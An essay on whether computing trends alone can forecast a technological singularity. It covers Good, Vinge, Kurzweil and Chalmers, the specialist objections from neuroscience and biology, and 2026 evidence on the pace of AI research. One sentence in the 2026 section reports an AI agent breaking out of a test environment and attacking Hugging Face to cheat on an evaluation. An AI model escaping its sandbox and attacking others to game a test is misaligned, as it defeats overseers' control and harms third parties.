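# Can computer science alone analyse the technological singularity? The objection from specialised knowledge

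## What the singularity claim says and which sciences it touches

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee or control. Its proponents, who think it is likely or already under way, argue chiefly from progress in computing. Computers have become more powerful at a fast and fairly steady rate, programs now do work that used to need a person, and designing better computers and programs is itself work of that kind. Specialist critics from biology, medicine, neuroscience and economics object that this argument neglects specialised knowledge, meaning the facts, methods and practical skill that a field's practitioners have and outsiders usually lack, such as how a synapse changes or why a drug trial takes years.

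Whether computer science can settle the matter without those fields depends on which claim is meant, because people have used "singularity" for several different claims since the 1950s.

### The history of the term

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early electronic computers. In his memorial essay *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing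 the conversation, and the passage does not mention thinking machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The British scientist B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that it was "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine of ordinary ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He offered no proof,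 so the step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it began as an informed guess about engineering costs.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought von Neumann had meant only normal progress. Vinge saw greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity, without which the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches". He listed four ways it might come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people and computers might become so closely linked that together they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not try to predict what would follow,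 because the new minds would be to people roughly what people are to animals.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularised the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. The book's first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to people with today's abilities, while people who merge with their machines would be able to keep up. He derives this from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially through a succession of S-curves. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

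### Three meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these ideas into three schools: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon (Yudkowsky 2007). An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, matches them to Kurzweil, Good and Vinge respectively. Accelerating change means that technology helps produce more technology, so each century brings more of it than the last. An intelligence explosion means that machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The event horizon, a term for the boundary of a black hole, means a future that nobody can foresee because minds greater than ours will shape it.

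Any one of these could be true without the others. Technology might keep speeding up for a century because people keep making better tools, with no machine ever designing its successor. An intelligence explosion might start in a decade when most other technology had stopped advancing. Accelerating change and the event horizon even conflict, since the strong version of accelerating change holds that progress follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend, while Vinge gave a date for the onset but thought extrapolation could not reveal the world afterwards. Evidence for one meaning is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a long run of falling computer prices supports accelerating change but doesn't show whether a machine can do the work of a chip designer.

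### Three steps, and the sciences that bear on each

Most versions of the forecast that matter to medicine or the economy run through the same chain:

1. Matching: machines come to match human thinking.
2. Self-improvement: those machines then improve machines faster than people can.
3. Spread: the gains reach medicine, biology and the economy.

Computer science bears most directly on matching human thinking, because computer scientists build the machines and measure what they can do. Psychology is relevant because human thinking sets the standard. Neuroscience matters to the extent that builders must learn from the brain, and that extent is one of the main points in dispute. Good thought they would have to learn a fair amount. He opens his paper by saying that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires more understanding of "the human brain or human thought or both", and he devotes much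 of it to a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. If Good was right, progress in brain research limits progress in AI. Specialists may add that such research gets harder the deeper it goes, which Paul Allen and Mark Greaves call the complexity brake.

The word "compute" has two senses that are easily confused. A digital computer follows stored instructions to change discrete symbols step by step. In the broad sense, computation is any process that turns inputs into outputs by a rule, with or without a digital computer. A slide rule computes in the broad sense because the user sets two lengths and reads off a product, but it stores no instructions and handles no discrete symbols. The brain might likewise compute without being a digital computer, though neuroscientists disagree over what "computer" should mean. Showing that the brain is not a digital computer therefore does not by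 itself show that a digital computer cannot do what the brain does.

Analysing self-improvement may take more than computer science. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI systems improve their own software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because it requires only training new models, while the production loop has the longest, because it requires building new factories. AI will probably automate the software loop first and the production loop last. If the software loop can drive an explosion by itself, people who study algorithms are well placed to judge the self-improvement step. Otherwise, the forecast also depends on physics, materials science, manufacturing and the economics of investment.

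Spread involves the widest range of fields. Biologists and physicians know how long cells take to grow and how long a trial must follow its patients, and economists study what happens to output when one input becomes cheap and others stay scarce. These fields share the concept of a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine in the laboratory and one at a desk. A machine that does the desk work instantly cuts the total to nine months, and a machine a thousand times cleverer can't cut it further unless it can also shorten the laboratory work. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom a calendar year would be like a millennium. That might be nearly right in pure mathematics, but where researchers have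 to wait for mice to age, it holds only if they can find a way around the wait.

The steps can also fail separately. Slow clinical trials would delay new medicines but would not affect an intelligence explosion, which in Good's sense needs only matching and self-improvement. A discovery that neurons do far more than most people suppose would count only against matching, and only if machines have to work as brains do.

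### Who can forecast it, and what would limit it

Disputes over the singularity often confuse the question of which discipline is competent to forecast one with the question of what would limit one. If a fact about neurons or drug trials limits a singularity, it does so no matter who points it out. A person may also know everything about neurons and still be poor at forecasting how machines will develop.

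Vinge's paper describes a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. Vinge reports that most participants expected hardware as powerful as the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than was generally believed, which could leave those computers short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge accepted that in this last case there might never be a singularity, because engineers would fail to automate hardware design and hardware performance would level off. How much a neuron computes is a question for neuroscience, and counting transistors cannot answer it. But neuroscientists would not necessarily have made a better forecast in 1992,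 since a machine might reach human ability with much less equipment than evolution used.

No single discipline covers the whole chain either. According to Ulam, von Neumann regretted late in life that one brain could no longer have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics, let alone medicine or economics. Kurzweil questions the competence of the specialists themselves, accusing many scientists of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that they are so absorbed in the difficulties of their present work that they miss where their own field is heading. Even if every biologist misjudged the field in this way, the limits they describe could still be real.

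The phrase "computer science alone" is mostly the critics' description. Good based his paper partly on talks at a conference on biocommunications at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles. One of Vinge's four routes is biological. Kurzweil's book has a chapter of some sixty pages on reverse-engineering the brain and a long section on genetics that covers cancer, heart disease and ageing. It also answers the objections from analog processing and from the complexity of neurons. The critics' description is still partly right, because Vinge took his dates from the trend in hardware, and Kurzweil tells the history of life as a history of information processing, with DNA as "a precise digital mechanism". A biologist therefore has a stronger case for objecting that Kurzweil treats biology as a branch of computing than that he ignores it.

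### The word in 2026

Several leaders of technology companies now say that the singularity has begun. Kahn (2026) collected their remarks in *Welcome to the singularity*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered it on January 1, though their letter also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's economic evidence was that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that the number of companies incorporating through one of its products had more than doubled. Those figures measure spread and come from one firm. Kahn also cites an analysis of US Census data that found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones.

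Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used nearly the same words as Musk on a podcast in July: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an industry analyst, Brian Jackson, who thought the incident did not prove that the singularity had arrived, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026) also rejected Altman's statement in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Part of the disagreement is over the definition. Jackson wanted to see machines that set their own goals and sustain themselves, which none of Yudkowsky's three meanings requires. Altman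 had argued in 2025 that the singularity would be "gentle", arriving by degrees while daily life looks normal, whereas Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break, with human-level AI around 2029 and the merger of people and computers around 2045.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most developed case in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI raising the pace of science and technology until people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it has begun. He pointed to AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, drugs in trials that AI had largely designed, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He also said that AI was now contributing to its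 own development. He placed the general speeding-up of science in "the coming years", so by his account the acceleration has begun to spread, but most of that spread is still to come.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used a more cautious image when he closed Google's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". In June he repeated the image at Stanford, where he expected people to recognise the foothills only in ten years' time, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Like Altman, Musk and Clark, Hassabis helped to found a company that builds AI, so all four see the results early and have a stake in how others interpret them. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*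 (2026), he thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive in four years or sooner, so he places the start of the era before the first step in the chain is complete.

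## The view that computing is the deciding factor

Proponents can treat computing as the deciding factor because most of them believe that thinking depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of, a view philosophers call functionalism. An adding machine can be built from brass gears or transistors, because it adds through the way its parts interact. If thinking works the same way, silicon may be able to support it, as neurons do. Neuroscience would then help engineers mainly by giving them clues about how a thinking system is organised.

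The philosopher David Chalmers accepts a strong version of this premise but relies on only a weak one in his argument for a singularity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) holds that a system which duplicated a brain's outputs and internal computational structure would also duplicate the important inner aspects of its mind, including consciousness. In his argument about machines, though, he defines intelligence purely by behaviour. A program that designs better computers than any engineer counts as intelligent even if it understands and feels nothing. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might have no mind, but a mindless system with the same outputs would change the world just as much.

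### Chalmers's argument

By "AI" Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

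Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of will or deliberate prevention. He adds in a footnote that a shortage of resources might or might not count as a defeater. That leaves a good deal open, since a critic who points to scarce chips or slow factories is describing such a shortage.

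Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulation that reproduces human behaviour is AI by definition. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument relies on facts about synapses, genes or brain regions. Chalmers also allows that the brain may not be a digital computer. If it exploits unusual quantum processes, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, engineers could build machines that exploit them too. This reply preserves the conclusion but somewhat weakens the computing case, because the falling price of ordinary chips would not help predict when such machines might arrive.

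Whether people can extend AI to greater intelligence depends on how they first produce it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same weakness, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms, however, nearly always have room for improvement. Chalmers thinks that AI will either come from an extendible method or help people find one.

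Amplification is Good's intelligence explosion, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. When Chalmers considers how the thesis might fail, he supposes instead that the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never passes about 21%, however many generations follow. The argument therefore depends on an unmeasured assumption about the returns to design effort. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that such defences rest on scientifically implausible growth assumptions.

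Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", which requires only faster chips, not greater intelligence. If human-level machines take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes them one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, though Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are near them. The calculation assumes that every step in making a chip speeds up along with the designers.

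His own forecast was much more cautious than these scenarios. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the biggest obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil relied on trends in hardware and explained them by a general law. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he said that an evolutionary process builds on the order it has already created, so order grows exponentially, and so do "returns" such as speed and cost-effectiveness. He counts technology as such a process. His best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He told Edge that chips were the fifth technology to continue this exponential growth, after electromechanical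 calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) includes a mathematical model of the growth of computing power. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so both knowledge and power grow exponentially.

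Under the second assumption, only computing power limits new knowledge. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, because experiments or ideas were also scarce, W would grow roughly as the square of time and each doubling would take longer than the last. If the rate rose more than proportionately with computing power, W would become infinite at a finite date, and economists study this possibility as a condition for runaway growth. The model therefore assumes that computing is decisive and cannot be independent evidence for that view.

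Kurzweil extends the law to medicine because he regards biology as a field that is turning into an information technology. Once researchers can read genes as data, simulate their effects and write new sequences, he expects their tools to improve at the pace of computers. In a 2005 talk that the Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised, his exponential curves included the cost of sequencing each base pair of DNA, and he said that "information technology is encompassing everything". (He also argues from the small size of the genome that the brain's design must be fairly simple.)

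Genome sequencing is a good example for Kurzweil. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. It halved roughly every 14 months, in line with the doubling every 12 to 15 months that he claimed in the talk. But the fall was uneven. The cost plunged after 2007, when new machines came into use, and declined much more slowly after about 2015. These figures also cover only reading DNA, which is one step towards a treatment.

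### Objections to the curves

Some of the sharpest critics also study trends. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used, argued that growth in nature follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. A forecaster cannot tell this curve from an exponential using early data. When a logistic process has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is only about 11% higher, a difference that ordinary scatter in the data can hide. When Modis fitted a logistic curve to the milestones, the present fell near the midpoint, which implied that the pace of change was about to slow.

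Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, criticised a chart in which Kurzweil plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales the points fall on a line that runs down to the present. Kelly objected that such a chart would point to "now" whenever somebody drew it. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap between each event and the next is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points form a straight line. A historian in 1900 who remembered events from 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900.

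Kurzweil also wrote that humanity was approaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere and seems to have a knee only because of the scale of the graph. Stretching the vertical axis tenfold makes the knee appear more than three doublings earlier.

Kurzweil's main reply was that each technology does follow an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one levels off. He made this point in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his answer to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had asked whether he chose data points to fit his curves. Kurzweil said that adding more points only made the trend clearer, and that they showed a "cascade" of S-curves. Such a cascade can grow exponentially. If each technology lasts twenty years and has a ceiling a thousand times higher than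 the last, the series doubles about every two years even though each curve flattens.

This is a good answer for the century of computing that Kurzweil's data cover, because the price and speed of a calculator can be measured and do not depend on what a historian finds memorable. It is weaker as a forecast, because the trend continues only if a new technology replaces each old one, and growth across a series of technologies can also level off. In 2005 Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing and nanotubes to replace transistors, but AI chips still use silicon transistors. Much of the recent growth in computing power has come from specialised designs and from companies buying far more chips.

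### How much computing a brain does

To turn the curves into a date for human-level machines, Kurzweil estimated how many operations the brain performs each second. He took 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and supposed that each connection can act about 200 times a second, because a neuron needs some five milliseconds to reset. The product is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or roughly 10¹⁶. He also scaled up from programs that reproduce the work of small parts of the brain, such as those that process sound, and got between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. He therefore regarded 10¹⁶ as a cautious estimate of the speed needed to match human abilities.

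Uploading a particular person, which means running that person's own mind on a computer, would take more. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal at a connection, to capture what happens inside the branches of the neuron, and arrived at about 10¹⁹. The total is sensitive to some of the factors and hardly at all to others:

| Change to one factor | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| None (Kurzweil's figures) | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
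| 86 billion neurons, a more recent count | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10,000 connections per neuron | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| One signal a second at each connection | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 calculations for each signal | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

Later estimates varied even more. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that brain emulation would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a simple model of firing neurons is enough, 10²² if it must simulate electrical activity within each neuron, and 10⁴³ if it must simulate single molecules. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's performance without copying its workings. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The computing case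 therefore depends on neuroscience to determine the right level of detail.

Proponents answer that, with exponential growth, even large errors in the estimate cause fairly short delays. At Kurzweil's rate of about one doubling a year, a thousandfold error delays his date by ten years. If the doublings continue, a biologist who shows that neurons do a million times more than he supposed, raising the estimate from 10¹⁶ to 10²², has postponed the date by about twenty years. Only the most extreme estimates, such as the one for single molecules, would postpone it for most of a century.

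However, computing power alone was not enough, and Chalmers was right to focus on software. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, but nobody knew how to make it think.

### The case in 2026

Recent proponents of the argument rarely count neurons. They measure what AI systems can do, especially in AI research, because an intelligence explosion requires machines that improve machines.

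METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a system has a 50% chance of completing it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

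In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend held, the horizon would be about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in late 2027 and well over a working year in late 2028.

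Modis's objection also applies to this extrapolation. METR considered a logistic curve and rejected it because the growth shows no sign of slowing. METR also notes that with data from only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore support rapid growth up to now, but the ceiling remains unknown.

Statisticians have also examined the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026),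 allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

There is a larger gap between test tasks and ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projections for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR gives reasons to expect some gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work. METR has also begun to test judgement. Its staff found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue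 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but newer models came "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

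METR looked for the gain in speed using internal information from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A small experiment offers more open evidence that newer models speed up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster with either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the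 others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold gain, though on a single task.

Some of Anthropic's acceleration may come from additional computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on research labour raised to the power 0.55 and on computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the number of computers stays fixed, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast, because researchers have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more computing power to match its more productive researchers, and that counting this growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

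Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability from the same computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. The computing case therefore depends less on Kurzweil's chip curves and more on the software loop, which needs no new factories. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research.

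METR's horizons are based on software tasks, Anthropic's share counts research on its own models, and Kaplan's algorithmic gains concern how efficiently companies train models. All of this work is done on computers, where an AI system can run experiments itself, often within hours, and a program can check many of the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where AI has lately proved famous conjectures. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

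Chalmers anticipated the difficulty of generalising from one ability to another. His argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence if some ability, such as programming, helps machines create systems with more of that same ability. That ability could then grow explosively. Most of the abilities people care about, including the ability to do science, may not reinforce themselves in this way, and they would grow explosively only to the extent that they increase along with one that does. Chalmers called it a substantive question whether any given ability is linked to a self-reinforcing one.

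## The objection from specialised knowledge

Specialist critics argue that scientific understanding does not grow just because computing does. Computing trends measure speed, price and capacity, and all three can improve while a field still lacks the theory, technique or practical skill it needs for its next advance. The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, gives the example of the "lab on a chip", a device that makes many measurements from one drop of blood. Enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform medical diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more physiological data than they could use, and that more would help little without advances in systems biology, pathology and physiology.

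Most critics who raise this objection conclude only that a singularity will come later than Kurzweil expects, or that nobody can date it. A few conclude that it cannot happen at all. Slow progress in biology is evidence for a later date, but it does not show that a singularity is impossible, since the field may still make the necessary advances.

### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had already founded an institute for brain science when he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were answering Kurzweil's date of 2045. The outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps, roughly as follows:

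1. Faster hardware is not enough. It would only run today's software faster, and a singularity needs smarter software.
2. There are three ways to get such software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, which had only scraped the surface of cognition.
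4. Duplicating a brain requires knowledge of how its parts behave as well as a scan of where they are, and that knowledge was scarce too.
5. An equivalent built from scratch was also far off, because AI research was not improving exponentially and faced similar difficulties.

Allen and Greaves use an analogy, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, to explain why we need to know how the parts behave. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the diagram doesn't show how the parts work together.

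The complexity brake slows all three routes. In the passages reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves write that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more "specialized knowledge" they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories must become. Progress is also irregular. For example, nobody could have predicted when scientists would discover long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after repeated use.

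A simple model shows how such a brake could work. Suppose each level of understanding takes twice as much effort as the one before, and the effort going into neuroscience doubles every decade. Scientists then gain one level per decade, so understanding grows only linearly while effort grows exponentially. A sudden thousandfold increase in effort, which AI researchers might one day supply, would eventually add ten levels, or a century's progress at the old rate. The brake therefore matters most before machines can do the research. Allen and Greaves thought people would have to get through this stage unaided, because they believed advanced software needs a "prior scientific understanding" of human cognition. AI systems built since 2011 have tested that premise.

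Chip-making kept improving exponentially even as each advance became harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling under Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept hiring more of them. Allen and Greaves do not give the numbers needed to judge whether neuroscience could do the same. AI Impacts' main criticism is that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, a reader who knows only that progress is slow and that much remains to be done cannot tell whether 2045 is too early.

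### Kurzweil's reply to Allen

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves in the same magazine within weeks. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that mostly sides with Allen, quotes both essays at length. Allen and Greaves had written that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. The behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, and he thought technology as a whole was predictable in the same way, even though single research projects are not. The comparison is weak. Averaging works in a gas because vast numbers of molecules move almost independently under rules that do not change. Research projects are far fewer, and a shared obstacle, such as a missing theory of memory, can hold up all of them at once.

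Kurzweil also thought Allen had exaggerated the brain's complexity. Allen and Greaves had contrasted a computer's billions of identical transistors with a brain in which evolution and environment have refined every circuit individually. Kurzweil objected that such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, whereas the genome holds the brain's design in tens of millions (an inference that the biologist P. Z. Myers had attacked the year before). He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, including about a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex, its folded outer layer. He granted that experience and learning add a great deal of information, but said the same is true of AI systems.

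Christof Koch, the chief scientific officer of Allen's institute, disputed this picture when he reviewed Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* for *Science* in February 2013. According to the extracts in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, Koch found Kurzweil's knowledge of neuroscience "simply inadequate to the task". Kurzweil had mistaken the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for cortex, and apical dendrites, which receive signals, for axons, which send them. These errors damage Kurzweil's authority more than his forecast. Koch's more important point was that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, each with its own shape, signals and active genes, rather than "billions of identical LEGO blocks".

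In 2023 an international project raised the count, sorting the cells of the human brain into more than 3,000 types. If 86 billion neurons were divided equally among 3,000 types, each type would still have nearly 30 million members, so the brain has a great deal of repetition as well as variety. But even a compact design can take a long time to discover. A modern encryption key, for example, may be only 32 bytes long, yet nobody can work it out by studying the messages it protects.

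Kurzweil's other answer was that progress in every field looks slow to the people working in it. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes his story of biochemists who, in 1990, had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and thought the whole would take a century. At a constant speed it would have taken 10,000 years, but with output doubling every year it would have taken about fourteen, and the project finished in 2003.

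The story is a fair warning to specialists who extrapolate from their own recent progress. But sequencing had a known, fixed endpoint of about three billion pairs of DNA letters. The work was also a matter of collecting data, and a neuroscientist had already questioned whether collecting data brings understanding.

### Linden on data and insight

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *The Singularity is Far* for the website Boing Boing in July 2011. He accepts that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system and that the instruments of neuroscience are improving exponentially. But he objects that Kurzweil conflates "biological data collection with biological insight".

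Biologists learned from the human genome sequence that gene duplication is more common than they had thought, and that people have fewer genes than expected but more complicated controls on them. The sequence did not show what makes humans unique or how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. Geneticists made a bigger conceptual advance when they learned how chemical tags on DNA silence genes, and Linden credits such advances to slow, small-scale science. His other example is the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. He calls it a wonderful tool for researchers that has produced few "Eureka!" moments.

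If data grow exponentially and understanding grows linearly, as Linden believes, then understanding rises with the logarithm of the data. Each doubling of the data adds the same amount of insight, so going from one million recordings to two million adds no more than going from one to two. Koch went further and wrote that understanding "increases sublinearly". He pointed out that basic questions about the circuits of the cortex, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel posed in 1962, were still open fifty years later. But "sublinearly" is ambiguous. If Koch meant only that understanding grows more slowly than the data, it might grow as the square root of the data. If the data doubled every year, understanding would then double every two years. That is still exponential growth, so Kurzweil would only have to change his dates.

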